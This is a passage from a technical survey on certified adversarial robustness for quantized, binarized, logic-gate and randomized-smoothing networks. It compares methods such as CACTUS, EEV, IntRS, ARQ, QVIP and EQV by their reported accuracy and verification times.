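| 0.25 | 51.27 / 32.65 | 48.16 / 31.89 | 49.38 / 28.81 |
| 0.5 | 50.87 / 28.50 | 48.24 / 28.14 | 46.29 / 27.86 |
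| 1 | 21.25 / 15.42 | 20.45 / 16.72 | 19.66 / 15.89 |

A larger η makes the network less sensitive to conversion but less accurate before it. At 0.1, conversion to int8 removes more than half of the certified accuracy. At 0.5, it removes almost none, but the network starts with less. At 1, the network is stable but its accuracy is poor. Xu and Singh chose 0.25, which gave the best int8 results. Certified accuracy was about one point higher than at 0.5, a difference similar to the standard deviation between training runs that they report for comparable networks. The improvement in standard accuracy was clearer.

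It is unclear why 8-bit rounding would require η near 0.25. For weights between −1 and 1, the 8-bit step is about 0.008 and the largest rounding error is about 0.004, so 0.25 is more than 60 times that error. According to the theorem, η = 0.25 covers steps of up to 0.5, which would leave only five values between −1 and 1. Even η = 0.1 is about 25 times the largest rounding error, yet the network trained with it did badly in int8.

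The number also looks implausible compared with the weights. A neuron in the later convolutional layers of this network has 1,152 inputs, and its weights usually start training with magnitudes around 0.04. A change of 0.25 could reverse the sign of nearly all of them. If the search found the worst change of that size, it would be surprising if the network kept any accuracy.

CACTUS takes its search from *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020), which measures the change relative to the size of each layer's weights. The paper avoids one fixed value because weights differ in size from layer to layer, and because with ReLU activations, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. In its experiments, relative changes of 0.1% to 0.5% improved robustness notably, but 2% reduced it.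 Changing every weight of about 0.04 by 0.25 would be a relative change of about 600%.

One explanation is that the search stops far short of the limit, so η overstates the changes the network undergoes in training. Wu and colleagues use a single gradient step by default and found that five or ten steps gave almost the same robustness. Another possibility is that the code measures η in other units, such as quantization steps. In that case, 0.5 would be exactly the largest error from rounding to nearest, but the published definition applies η to the weights directly.

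A large η may also compensate for errors that the theorem leaves out, such as the rounding of activations. Conversion to fp16 should hardly change the weights, but the network trained with η = 0.1 lost about eight points of both standard and certified accuracy. As in the SABR results, this unexpected loss suggests that the conversion procedure also affects accuracy.

Xu and Singh also took one of the networks trained for pruning, whose training had not included weight changes meant to imitate rounding, and converted it to int8. Its certified accuracy after conversion was 21.64%, compared with 1.12% for SABR and 28.81% for CACTUS trained for quantization. Much of the improvement over SABR therefore seems to come from making the network less sensitive to weight changes in general.

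A few small experiments could distinguish between these explanations. One could measure how far the search moves the weights in each layer and compare this with the real rounding error. Converting the weights and the activations separately would show which causes the losses. Training with η close to half a step, around 0.004 for weights between −1 and 1, would test the theorem's prediction. Xu and Singh report quantized results only for fp16 and int8, so it is not yet known whether one CACTUS network can serve a wider range of formats, such as 4-bit or 6-bit integers.

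## Other discrete designs: binarized networks, logic-gate networks and integer smoothing

QA-IBP and CACTUS keep an ordinary layered network and adapt its training to the proof. Other methods change the network so that exact proofs take little computation, either by reducing its weights and activations to single bits or by replacing its neurons with logic gates. Randomized smoothing changes the guarantee so that it applies to a vote over many noisy runs of the network.

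### Binarized neurons as counting constraints

In a binarized network, every weight is −1 or 1 (or 0 if training has removed the connection) and every hidden activation is 0 or 1. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, presented EEV, a system that trains such networks and verifies them exactly. It relies on the fact that a one-bit neuron only counts. Take a neuron with inputs a, b and c and weights 1, −1 and 1, which outputs 1 when

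a − b + c ≥ 1.

Adding 1 to both sides gives

a + (1 − b) + c ≥ 2,

so the neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least two of the statements "a is 1", "b is 0" and "c is 1" are true.

Batch normalization, which rescales each sum using constants from training, only moves the threshold, or reverses the comparison if the scale is negative. Because the sum is an integer, EEV can round the threshold to an integer. A device that stores this integer needs no floating-point arithmetic in the hidden layers. If it computes the normalization in floating point instead, a sum very close to the threshold could fall on the wrong side, and the certificate might not hold. The scores in the last layer share a single scale, so comparing two classes also requires only counting.

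Pixels need separate treatment because they have more than two values. EEV rounds each pixel to a multiple of a step s, which can be 1/255 to imitate 8-bit images, or 2ε for a network trained at radius ε. With the larger step, the box around an image is one step wide, so each pixel can round to only two values within it, except at ties. For MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the grid then has three levels. The larger step makes the search much smaller, and Jia and Rinard found that the choice of step had no noticeable effect on test accuracy. The rounding is part of the certified network, so the device must round its images in the same way.

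### How the solver works

Checking robustness now means determining whether any setting of the bits satisfies all the constraints and gives a wrong class the highest score. A SAT solver does this by guessing the value of a bit, working out what follows, and repeating until it finds a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, it adds a constraint that rules out the combination of guesses responsible. A solution is an adversarial example, and if there is none, the network is robust, so EEV is sound and complete.

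Ordinary SAT solvers accept only clauses, which require at least one of several statements to be true. A common way to translate a constraint that counts n statements against a threshold k into clauses adds on the order of n × k extra variables and clauses. EEV's solver, MiniSatCS, handles each counting constraint directly by tracking how many of its statements are known to be true or false. In the example, once a and c are both 1, the output is 1 whatever b is. Inferring the output from the inputs in this way is the same as IBP on a one-bit neuron, where each interval contains only 0, only 1 or both.

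The solver can also work backwards from the output. If the output has to be 1 and a is 0, then b must be 0 and c must be 1. Backward reasoning and guessing make the method exact, whereas IBP alone is often inconclusive. According to Jia and Rinard, handling the counts directly made verification more than 100 times faster than with an unmodified solver.

### Training networks that the solver can handle

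EEV trains the network adversarially on inputs found by PGD, without using interval bounds. It also shapes the network so that the solver can check it quickly after training.

Removing connections makes each count shorter. The usual method sets weights below a threshold to zero, but in convolutional networks most of the weights it removes are in the large fully connected layer, and the convolutional layers stay dense. Jia and Rinard's alternative, BinMask, gives every weight a second trainable number that switches it on or off, so the network learns which connections to keep separately from what sign each should have. On a small MNIST network at radius 0.1, both methods removed just over 80% of the weights. In the two convolutional layers, the usual method removed 16% and 40%, while BinMask removed about 90%. With BinMask, the mean solving time on 40 images fell from 756 seconds to 0.002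 seconds, and standard accuracy fell from 97.59% to 97.35%.

BinMask was not enough for a larger network, so EEV also adds a penalty on high thresholds to the training loss. If a neuron outputs 1 when at most b of its statements are true, the solver can conclude that the output is 0 only once b + 1 statements are known to be true, which means 149 statements when b is 148 but only four when b is 3. For an adversarially trained MNIST network at radius 0.3, the penalty lowered the mean threshold from 148.3 to 2.7 and the mean solving time from over 2,400 seconds to 0.005. Standard accuracy fell from 98.88% to 96.26%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the penalty reduced standard accuracy much more, from 53.91% to 35.17%, but raised accuracy under attack from 15.32% to 24.69%.

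The gradient caused another problem. The customary straight-through estimator for binarized neurons blocks the gradient g whenever the neuron's sum r is outside the range from −1 to 1. Networks trained this way appeared robust to PGD but often weren't, because the blocked gradients also weakened the attack. EEV replaces the sharp cut-off with a smooth one,

gradient passed back = (1 − tanh²(αr)) × g,

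and at the start of each epoch chooses the α that makes PGD most successful. In the last ten epochs, whenever PGD fails on an image, the solver looks for an adversarial example to train on instead.

| Gradient rule, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp cut-off | 35.42% | 22.79% | 11.13% |
| Smooth cut-off, fixed α | 38.79% | 24.98% | 14.70% |
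| Smooth cut-off, adapted α | 35.17% | 24.69% | 20.08% |
| Adapted α and solver's examples | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% |

EEV's verifier is complete, so the gap between the last two columns can't come from loose bounds. With the sharp cut-off, about half of the images that survived PGD had an adversarial example that PGD missed.

### Accuracy, speed and later work on binarized networks

Jia and Rinard compared EEV with Xiao and colleagues' published results for real-valued networks of the same architectures. The small architecture has two convolutional layers and the large one has four. Each cell gives standard accuracy, certified accuracy and the mean verification time per image.

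| Dataset and radius | EEV, small | EEV, large | Real-valued, small | Real-valued, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.44 / 89.29 (0.016 s) | 97.46 / 91.68 (0.11 s) | 98.68 / 94.33 (5.5 s) | 98.95 / 95.6 (157 s) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.31 / 66.42 (0.015 s) | 96.36 / 77.59 (0.12 s) | 97.33 / 80.68 (7.1 s) | 97.54 / 59.6 (204 s) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.58 / 26.13 (0.027 s) | 47.35 / 30.49 (0.18 s) | 61.12 / 45.93 (66 s) | 61.41 / 41.4 (366 s) |
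| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 37.75 / 18.93 (0.033 s) | 35.00 / 22.55 (0.18 s) | 40.45 / 20.27 (61 s) | 42.81 / 19.8 (422 s) |

EEV was 338 to 2,441 times faster and never reached the 120-second limit. Setting up the problem took most of the time for the large real-valued networks. On MNIST at 0.1, it took 156.7 of the 157 seconds, because the real-valued method computes bounds on the hidden neurons for every image, while EEV can reuse its encoding of the network. Jia and Rinard copied the real-valued times from the earlier paper instead of rerunning the experiments, so hardware differences may have affected the ratios.

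At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the binarized networks trail the real-valued ones by 11 to 20 points of certified accuracy, although the EEV paper describes the two as comparable in most cases. The certified accuracy of the large real-valued MNIST network at 0.3 may be understated, because the solver ran out of time on 24.1% of the images. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, floating-point IBP had already reached a certified accuracy of about 32%, higher than both the binarized and the real-valued networks in the paper. The results are still strong for discrete networks. EEV's 22.55% at 8/255 matches the best certified accuracy that QA-IBP reached on CIFAR-10 at half that radius, with one-bit weights instead of 8-bit ones.

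Exact verification can also check more complicated properties. Jia and Rinard combined their small and large MNIST networks into a system that rejects an image unless both networks agree, so an attacker must make both choose the same wrong class. At radius 0.3, attacks existed for 17.21% of images, compared with 22.41% for the large network alone. Solving each check took about 0.003 seconds.

Anyone can check an adversarial example from EEV by running the network on it, but when MiniSatCS finds none, it produces no proof that another program can check. The standard proof format for SAT solvers has no rule for counting constraints. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) added such a rule, along with a new solver and a proof checker proven correct down to its machine code. The solver proved robustness in all 125 robust cases from a benchmark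 of 960, and the checker confirmed 124 of the proofs within the time limit. The best existing combination of solver and checker managed 77.

Building the checker also exposed a bug in their own solver that would have been hard to find with ordinary tests: the solver sometimes made incorrect inferences from a counting constraint. Such a bug could produce a false certificate even if the method itself is sound. The benchmark measures robustness by the number of flipped input bits, so its times can't be compared directly with EEV's.

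For networks that aren't robust, Yang and colleagues also estimate the number of adversarial inputs. With their default settings, the estimate has at least an 80% probability of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number. They obtained checked results for 86% of these queries.

*Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2024) relaxes the verification problem to get provable lower bounds instead of exact answers. It allows continuous inputs and can limit the total squared change to an image as well as the change to each pixel. Exact verification remains hard in the worst case. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) proves that verification is NP-complete when an occlusion can change each pixel by a different amount. This is still easier in theory than verifying many-bit networks, which Henzinger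 and colleagues identified as PSPACE-hard.

A binarized network is a good choice when the task is simple, the hardware handles single-bit operations efficiently and the developer wants a definite answer for each input. It is a poor choice for photographs because its standard accuracy is low, at least with the training methods used in EEV.

### Filters that become truth tables

Exact verification doesn't require one-bit weights, which limit what a neuron can compute. *Truth Table Net* (Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues, 2024) restricts the number of inputs instead. Each filter reads at most 16 bits and outputs one bit, but in between it can use any real-valued weights and a non-linear function. After training, a program runs the filter on all of its possible inputs, at most 65,536, and stores the outputs in a table. The table replaces the filter exactly, and the program can convert it into clauses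 for an ordinary SAT solver.

This also avoids a problem with rounding errors. Floating-point arithmetic fills in the table, but from then on the table defines the network. If the device uses the same table, it doesn't matter how closely the arithmetic followed the real-valued formula.

Benamira and colleagues used filters with nine inputs and a training set-up similar to EEV's. Their certified accuracy was higher than EEV's at small radii (95.12% on MNIST at 0.1 and 32.32% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255) but lower at large radii (66.24% on MNIST at 0.3 and 21.08% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255). Verification with a general-purpose solver took 0.012 to 0.065 seconds per image.

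A version with 16-input filters reached 41.6% standard accuracy on ImageNet, but its first layer uses floating-point weights. Benamira and colleagues report exact verification only on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Networks of logic gates

Each unit in a logic-gate network takes only two input bits. Two bits have four possible combinations, and a gate outputs 0 or 1 for each, so there are only 2⁴ = 16 possible gates, including AND, OR and XOR. In 2022, Petersen and colleagues introduced a way to train such networks, and *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) describes how it works.

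Training can't adjust a gate gradually, so the method replaces bits with numbers between 0 and 1 and gates with smooth formulas. AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. These formulas agree with the gates whenever a and b are bits. Each node has 16 trainable parameters, which determine the probability of each of 16 possible gates. The node outputs the average of the 16 formulas, weighted by these probabilities. Gradient descent can then shift probability from one gate to another. When training ends, each node keeps only its most probable gate.

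Suppose a node assigns a probability of 0.7 to AND and 0.3 to XOR. If both inputs are 1, AND gives 1 and XOR gives 0, so the node outputs 0.7 during training. After training, the node is fixed as an AND gate and outputs 1. Such differences can add up over many layers and lower accuracy, but they can't invalidate a certificate as long as the verifier analyses the fixed gates.

Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2026), in *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, list this error, vanishing gradients and slow training among the obstacles to larger networks. They trace all three to the way the 16 parameters describe a gate, and propose a more compact description. In the comparison by Benamira and colleagues, the largest network of the original design had 5.12 million gates and took 90 hours to train, but its standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 62.14%. On MNIST, 384,000 gates were enough for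 98.47%.

The finished circuit is easy to translate for a SAT solver. For a gate c = a AND b, three clauses are enough:

(not c, or a), (not c, or b), (c, or not a, or not b).

The first two clauses require both inputs to be 1 whenever c is 1, and the third requires c to be 1 when both inputs are. Each gate needs at most four such clauses, whereas a binarized neuron may have to count hundreds of inputs.

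In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) used an encoding of this kind to check networks they had trained in the ordinary way on tabular data. They verified global robustness and fairness, which concern all possible inputs rather than the neighbourhood of one test image. A fairness check compares pairs of inputs that differ only in a protected attribute, as in Giacobbe and colleagues' test on students' scores. A solver can search two copies of the circuit for such a pair that the network classifies differently.

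Global robustness similarly compares pairs of nearby inputs. A strict version would be almost impossible to satisfy, because any classifier that uses more than one class assigns different classes to nearby inputs on either side of a decision boundary. Definitions therefore usually exempt inputs that the network classifies with low confidence. Kresse and colleagues conclude that the circuits suit verification and still predict well, but this doesn't establish how robust a logic-gate network for images would be to small pixel changes.

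As of 2026, no published method seems to train these networks for certified robustness. Interval bounds would work in principle. Each smooth formula, and any weighted average of the formulas, is linear in a when b is fixed and linear in b when a is fixed, so its largest and smallest values over a box are at the four corners. A training method could therefore compute each node's bounds from four evaluations and minimise a loss on the outputs' bounds, as QA-IBP does.

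XOR gates might be an obstacle, because one uncertain input always makes an XOR's output uncertain. An AND gate with an uncertain input still outputs 0 if its other input is 0. Training on bounds would therefore probably favour gates like AND and OR, possibly at some cost in accuracy.

For now, logic-gate networks make the most sense for tabular data with a few important properties to prove, especially if the developer can build the gates directly into a chip. The verified circuit then closely matches the hardware.

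### Randomized smoothing and its guarantee

Exact solvers and interval bounds both become impractical for large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network. It runs the network on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most frequent answer. A small change to the input shifts the distribution of the noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the most frequent answer if that answer leads by a wide enough margin.

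Let f be the original network and g the smoothed classifier, which returns the class that f is most likely to choose when each pixel receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Suppose f chooses class A with a probability of at least p_A, and any other class with a probability of at most p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that g returns A for every image whose distance from the original is less than

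R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In practice p_B is set to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). The theorem holds for any f, however large and however it was trained. But f has to classify noisy images well for R to be useful, so developers train it on noisy images.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a real network, so the method estimates it by sampling. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 90,000 of 100,000 noisy runs return class A. Then p_A is at least about 0.897 with 99.9% confidence, and R is about 0.63. If all 100,000 runs agree, R is 3.81σ, the largest radius that this number of runs can certify. If p_A might be below one half, the method abstains.

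Unlike a QA-IBP certificate, this guarantee applies to the vote, so a single run of f could still be wrong, even without noise. It is also statistical, and at 99.9% confidence, certifying 10,000 images could produce up to ten false certificates on average. QA-IBP certificates and EEV's answers have no such error rate, although a bug could make them wrong.

The theorem applies to g with exact probabilities, but a device can take only a finite number of votes. Near the edge of the certified region, an attacker may be able to reduce class A's lead almost to nothing. A device that takes few votes could then abstain or return a different class, even though the certificate is correct.

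Smoothing with Gaussian noise also uses a different distance, L2, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, whereas the box limits each change separately. The corners of a box of radius ε around an image with d values are at an L2 distance of ε√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so covering the box of radius 2/255 requires an L2 radius of 0.43, and covering 8/255 requires 1.74. Certified accuracies for the two distances therefore can't be compared without this conversion, and the L2 radius needed to cover a box of the same ε grows with image size.

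### Smoothing in integer arithmetic

Ordinary smoothing needs floating-point arithmetic for the noise and usually for the network too. In 2021, Lin, Lou and colleagues, in *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, presented IntRS, which uses only integers at run time. It draws its noise from a discrete Gaussian distribution, which gives each grid point x a probability proportional to

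exp(−x² / (2σ²)).

An 8-bit network classifies the noisy images, and the device counts the votes. It looks up Φ⁻¹ in a precomputed table and returns R² instead of R to avoid computing a square root. Lin and colleagues used quantization-aware training on images with the same discrete noise. Sampling the noise for one batch of CIFAR-10 images took more than three minutes, so they sampled it in advance and shuffled it during training.

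They give two reasons for not rounding ordinary Gaussian noise. The first is that sampling it requires floating-point operations, though a device could avoid these by storing rounded noise in advance. They also argue that the rounding error would be hard to account for in the proof, but this isn't convincing. If the original pixel is an integer, adding noise and then rounding gives the same result as adding rounded noise. One can therefore treat the rounding as the first step of f, and Cohen's theorem still applies because it holds for any f. A device with stored, rounded Gaussian noise would have the same guarantee as ordinary smoothing.

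The proof for the discrete version assumes that the noise has the same distribution in every direction, which is true of continuous Gaussian noise but only approximately true on a grid. At σ = 0.25, or about 64 grey levels, this discrepancy should have very little effect.

Lin and colleagues tested a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on Caltech-101, which contains 9,144 larger photographs. Certified accuracy was similar to that of floating-point smoothing, though slightly lower in a few cases. It was higher than with ordinary noise followed by rounding, especially for large σ. The two kinds of noise are almost identical on an 8-bit grid, so this improvement probably has another cause.

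Their accuracy formula divides by the number of images on which the classifier doesn't abstain, so their figures can be higher than under the usual definition, which divides by all images. If the classifier abstains on 40 of 100 images and is correct at the required radius on 45 of the other 60, their formula gives 75%, while the usual definition gives 45%.

The main benefit of IntRS is speed. Lin and colleagues report that it is four to five times as fast as floating-point smoothing, though their measurements on a desktop processor show a somewhat wider range.

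| Dataset | Runs per image | Floating point | IntRS | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | 194.4 s | 55.8 s | 3.5 |
| Caltech-101 | 10,000 | 159.9 s | 29.5 s | 5.4 |

Even so, nearly a minute for one tiny image is far too slow for most uses. On an iPhone 11, the floating-point version took over eight minutes. Returning a class without a radius can take fewer votes, but it still multiplies the computation needed for every prediction, which removes much of the benefit of using a small integer network.

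### Choosing bit widths by certified radius

*ARQ*, first released in 2024 and revised in 2025, applies smoothing to a different problem, choosing a bit width for each layer. Some layers tolerate coarse rounding better than others, so the best width may vary between layers. With N possible widths for the weights and for the activations of each of L layers, there are N^(2L) combinations, too many to try. ARQ searches them with reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent makes choices and learns from a reward.

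The search starts from a floating-point network trained on noisy images. The agent goes through the layers and picks a bit width for each layer's weights and activations. The first and last layers stay at 8 bits. If the resulting network exceeds a limit on computation, the program lowers the bit widths one by one, starting from the back of the network. It then quantizes the network, trains it briefly and estimates its certified radius on 500 validation images with 500 noisy runs each. The reward is the change in average certified radius compared with the floating-point network.

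ARQ makes its search about 1.3 times faster by reusing information from the certification of the original network instead of testing every candidate from scratch. The published results come from a final certification with many more runs.

The average certified radius was a better reward than accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the floating-point ResNet-20 had an average radius of 0.539. With the radius as its reward, ARQ found a quantized network that reached 0.530 with about as much computation as a 3-bit network. Using accuracy on noisy images as the reward gave 0.518, and using the smoothed classifier's accuracy gave 0.512. Accuracy on noisy images is a poor reward because it also rises when the correct class gains votes on an image but still gets less than half of them, which doesn't increase the certified radius.

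But the average is also biased toward easy images. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds 0.76σ to its radius, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.60 on a hard one adds only 0.25σ. A network can therefore improve its average by becoming more certain about images it already classified well. A paper cited in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) calls the average certified radius "a poor metric for randomized smoothing" in its title.

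The table gives ARQ's results on ImageNet. Each cell contains the average certified radius, followed by the smoothed classifier's accuracy (%) on unaltered images.

| Network | σ | Floating point | ARQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.25 | 0.488 / 69.4 | 0.472 / 70.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.50 | 0.743 / 62.4 | 0.724 / 61.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.914 / 45.4 | 0.916 / 46.0 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.25 | 0.457 / 67.0 | 0.385 / 62.0 |
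| MobileNetV2 | 0.50 | 0.668 / 57.0 | 0.576 / 54.0 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1.00 | 0.846 / 44.4 | 0.774 / 41.6 |

ARQ matches the floating-point ResNet-50 at σ = 1.00 but is slightly behind at the lower noise levels. Its 0.002 advantage at σ = 1.00 is too small to mean much, since the evaluation used 500 images and the difference in accuracy is three images. MobileNetV2, a compact network, loses between 9% and 16% of its average radius. ARQ still had a larger radius than all five other quantization methods tested on both networks, including one that uses 4 bits in most layers.

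No deterministic method for quantized networks has approached this scale, but the radius allows only a small change per pixel when every pixel changes. ImageNet classifiers usually take images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels, or 150,528 values, so an L2 ball of radius 0.916 contains a box of radius 0.0024, or 0.6 of a grey level. Against an attacker who can change every pixel, the average certificate is weaker than the smallest one reported for QA-IBP. It is much stronger against changes to only a few pixels.

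ARQ appears to simulate integer arithmetic. Its quantization formula rounds each number to an integer and multiplies it by the scale, so the next layer computes with real numbers. The reported reduction to 1.5% of the floating-point network's computation is a count of theoretical bit operations, not a timing of integer code. A certificate from these experiments therefore applies to the simulated network. Anyone deploying an integer version would have to repeat the sampling on it, which is simple because smoothing only requires running the network.

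The search for ResNet-50 took about 72 hours on two GPUs, and fine-tuning and evaluation apparently took another 33. Developers do this work once for each network and noise level, but every prediction requires a new set of votes. Smoothing is therefore most useful for networks too large for any deterministic method, in applications that can run the network many times per input and accept a small, known error rate. For a battery-powered device that has to answer immediately, a smaller network with a deterministic certificate is a better choice.

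## Verifying the trained integer network

Training on interval bounds makes it likely that a proof of robustness exists for an image, but a verifier still has to find it. Lechner and colleagues run a verifier on every test image after training to measure certified accuracy.

The quickest check is a single pass of the interval rules over the whole box. If it fails, either the box contains an adversarial example or the bounds are too loose. The QA-IBP verifier determines which by attacking the network and splitting the box into smaller ones, where the bounds are tighter.

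### Splitting the box

The verifier keeps a list of boxes that might still contain an adversarial example. At the start, the list holds only the full box around the image. The verifier then repeats these steps:

1. Take a box from the list and compute interval bounds on the scores. If the predicted class's lower bound is above every other upper bound, discard the box and take the next one.
2. Otherwise, run projected gradient descent inside the box. If it finds an input with a different class, report that the network is vulnerable.
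3. If the attack fails, cut the box in two along its widest input dimension and add both halves to the list.

If the list becomes empty, the network is robust, because every allowed input was in some box that passed the test. If the verifier reports an adversarial input, anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input. The attack simulates the integer network's rounding, so it returns valid integer inputs.

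In the earlier last-layer example, the inputs are 100 and 60, each can change by up to 4, and class 1 wins ties. The box contains 9 × 9 = 81 inputs. The test fails because class 1's lower bound and class 2's upper bound are both 40, and the attack finds no misclassified input because class 1 wins everywhere in the box. The verifier then splits the first input's range into 96 to 100 and 101 to 104. In the upper half, class 1 scores at least 43 and class 2 at most 38, so the verifier discards that half. It keeps splitting the other half, and each split leaves a smaller box containing the corner (96, 64).

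### The termination proof and a gap in it

To prove that this process ends, Lechner and colleagues square the number of inputs in each box and add up the results. Every cut lowers this sum, and so does discarding a box. For example, cutting the 81 inputs into groups of 45 and 36 lowers it from 6,561 to 2,025 + 1,296 = 3,321. Since the sum is a whole number and can't be negative, the process has to stop. It can only stop with a correct answer, so the verifier is complete.

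The example shows a gap in this proof. The last remaining box contains only the input (96, 64), where both scores are 40. Class 1 wins the tie, so there is no attack to find, but the strict test fails and the verifier can't split a single input. As published, the procedure would never finish. To fix this, the verifier can run the network on the input when a box contains only one, and check the resulting class.

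Lechner and colleagues contrast their result with IBP verifiers for real-valued networks, which are incomplete. But the proof depends on the inputs being integers, and a floating-point classifier that reads 8-bit images also has finitely many possible inputs.

For images, the box is finite but too large to check one image at a time. With 784 pixels and a radius of 4 grey levels, each pixel can take up to nine values, so the box contains up to 9^784 images, or about 10^748. A fully black or white pixel can take only five values, but even if every pixel were limited to five, the box would contain about 10^548 images. At a radius of 1, it contains at most 3^784 images, or about 10^374.

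A network with few inputs can be verified by running it on every integer point in the input box. The ACAS Xu networks for collision avoidance have five inputs, so a box with a radius of 4 steps contains only 9^5 = 59,049 points. At a radius of 26 steps there are about 418 million, still few enough for a GPU to run the network on all of them.

### What splitting adds in practice

To measure the benefit of splitting, Lechner and colleagues compared the full verifier, limited to 20 seconds per image, with a version that computes the bounds once, runs the attack and then stops. The table shows the share of test images that each left undecided.

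| Dataset and radius | Bounds and attack only | With splitting |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| MNIST, 4 | 3.51% | 3.47% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 | 3.96% | 3.93% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 | 19.23% | 18.51% |

Each test set has 10,000 images, so at radius 4 splitting settled four more MNIST images and 72 more Fashion-MNIST images. Training mattered more than the verifier because it produced networks for which one pass of bounds and an attack settle most images.

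Splitting adds so little because most pixels start with equally wide ranges, so the verifier has to cut nearly all of them once before it cuts any of them twice. Splitting the input into a complete set of a million boxes cuts only about 20 of the 784 pixels and narrows the average pixel's range by less than 2%. The rule for choosing a pixel also ignores how much it affects the scores. If the code breaks ties by taking the first pixel, as such functions usually do, the first 20 cuts all fall in the top row of the image, where MNIST has only background. Cutting the pixels that most influence the margin would probably work better.

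A stronger verifier could substantially raise certified accuracy on Fashion-MNIST. At radius 4, QA-IBP has a certified accuracy of 59.8%, and the verifier leaves 18.5% of all test images undecided. The share of images on which the network is both correct and robust is therefore between 59.8% and 78.3%. On MNIST, it is between 95.6% and 99.1%.

### Bit-vector solvers

The oldest exact verifiers for many-bit networks use satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which extends SAT solving to formulas about objects such as integers or strings of bits. Giacobbe and colleagues' formulas, described earlier, represent every number in the network as a bit-vector, a fixed-length string of bits. The solver usually translates the whole formula into one about single bits, which makes the multiplications very large.

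Henzinger and colleagues shortened these formulas in three ways. They computed interval bounds first and removed the cases of each neuron's clamp that the bounds rule out. They also gave each sum only as many bits as its bounds require. A sum of 784 products of 6-bit numbers needs 23 bits in general, but 10 are enough if its bounds are −300 and 500. Finally, they reused multiplications. For example, if the formula already contains 3x, shifting its bits gives 6x.

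On a 6-bit MNIST network, this lowered the median time for solved images from 2,798 seconds to 5. The mean was still 90 seconds because a few images took very long. Nearly all the improvement came from the interval bounds. With all three changes, the solver finished 318 of 391 images. Without the simplified clamps, it finished 88. Leaving out either of the other two changes reduced the total by at most three.

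The encoding of such formulas also depends on the solver. In *Neural Model Checking* (2024), negative numbers slowed the solver Bitwuzla so much that the encoding had to sum the terms with positive and negative weights separately, then subtract one sum from the other.

### Integer programming

An integer linear program replaces the bits with whole-number variables and linear constraints. *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives each possible output of a neuron its own 0-or-1 variable. Exactly one of these variables must be 1, and the variable for output 40 can be 1 only if the scaled sum rounds to 40. Interval bounds again eliminate most of the variables. If the bounds show that the output lies between 28 and 41, only 14 variables remain.

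Zhang and colleagues compared QVIP with Henzinger's SMT verifier on 6-bit networks, with a limit of two hours per image. QVIP used 28 processor threads, while the SMT verifier could use only one. The table gives the share of MNIST images that each verifier decided.

| Hidden neurons | SMT, radius 1 | SMT, radius 4 | QVIP, radius 1 | QVIP, radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100% | 54.6% | 100% | 100% |
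| 100 | 83.7% | 0% | 100% | 87.9% |
| 64 and 32 | 42% | 0% | 100% | 24.5% |

With a single thread, QVIP still decided every image for the smallest network, and it was usually about a hundred times faster or more on images that both tools could solve, so the extra threads don't explain the difference.

The SMT results published by Henzinger and colleagues are probably for a smaller network than the one they describe. They describe two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 neurons, but Zhang and colleagues list the published network as having only the layer of 64. Zhang and colleagues' SMT results for that smaller network match Henzinger's almost exactly, and the same verifier did far worse on a network with both layers. Zhang and colleagues also specify 8-bit inputs, which supports reading a radius of 1 as one grey level.

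More bits don't necessarily make integer programming slower. For the networks with 100 hidden neurons at a radius of 10, QVIP decided 27.6% of the images at 6 bits. At 8 bits it decided all of them, in less than a second on average. The 8-bit network was more robust, and problems are hardest when the radius is close to the largest one at which the network is robust. Proofs are quick well below that radius, and attacks are easy to find well above it.

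QVIP assumes scales that are powers of two. PyTorch allows any real scale and adds an offset, called the zero point, to each integer. EQV, the verifier in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, handles this arithmetic. It tries bounds and a gradient attack before calling the integer-programming solver. It also needs fewer variables than QVIP, because it constrains the output to be an integer within half a step of the scaled sum instead of listing every possible output. An earlier encoding by Mistry, Saha and Biswas mixes integer and continuous variables, which the EQV paper describes as harder to solve.

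The next table gives EQV's results on 100 MNIST images per network, with 30 minutes per image. Each cell shows the percentages of images proved robust, attacked and undecided. The first and last rows add up to only 98%, perhaps because those two networks misclassified the remaining images.

| 8-bit network | Radius 4 | Radius 8 |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 100 | 96 / 2 / 0 | 89 / 9 / 0 |
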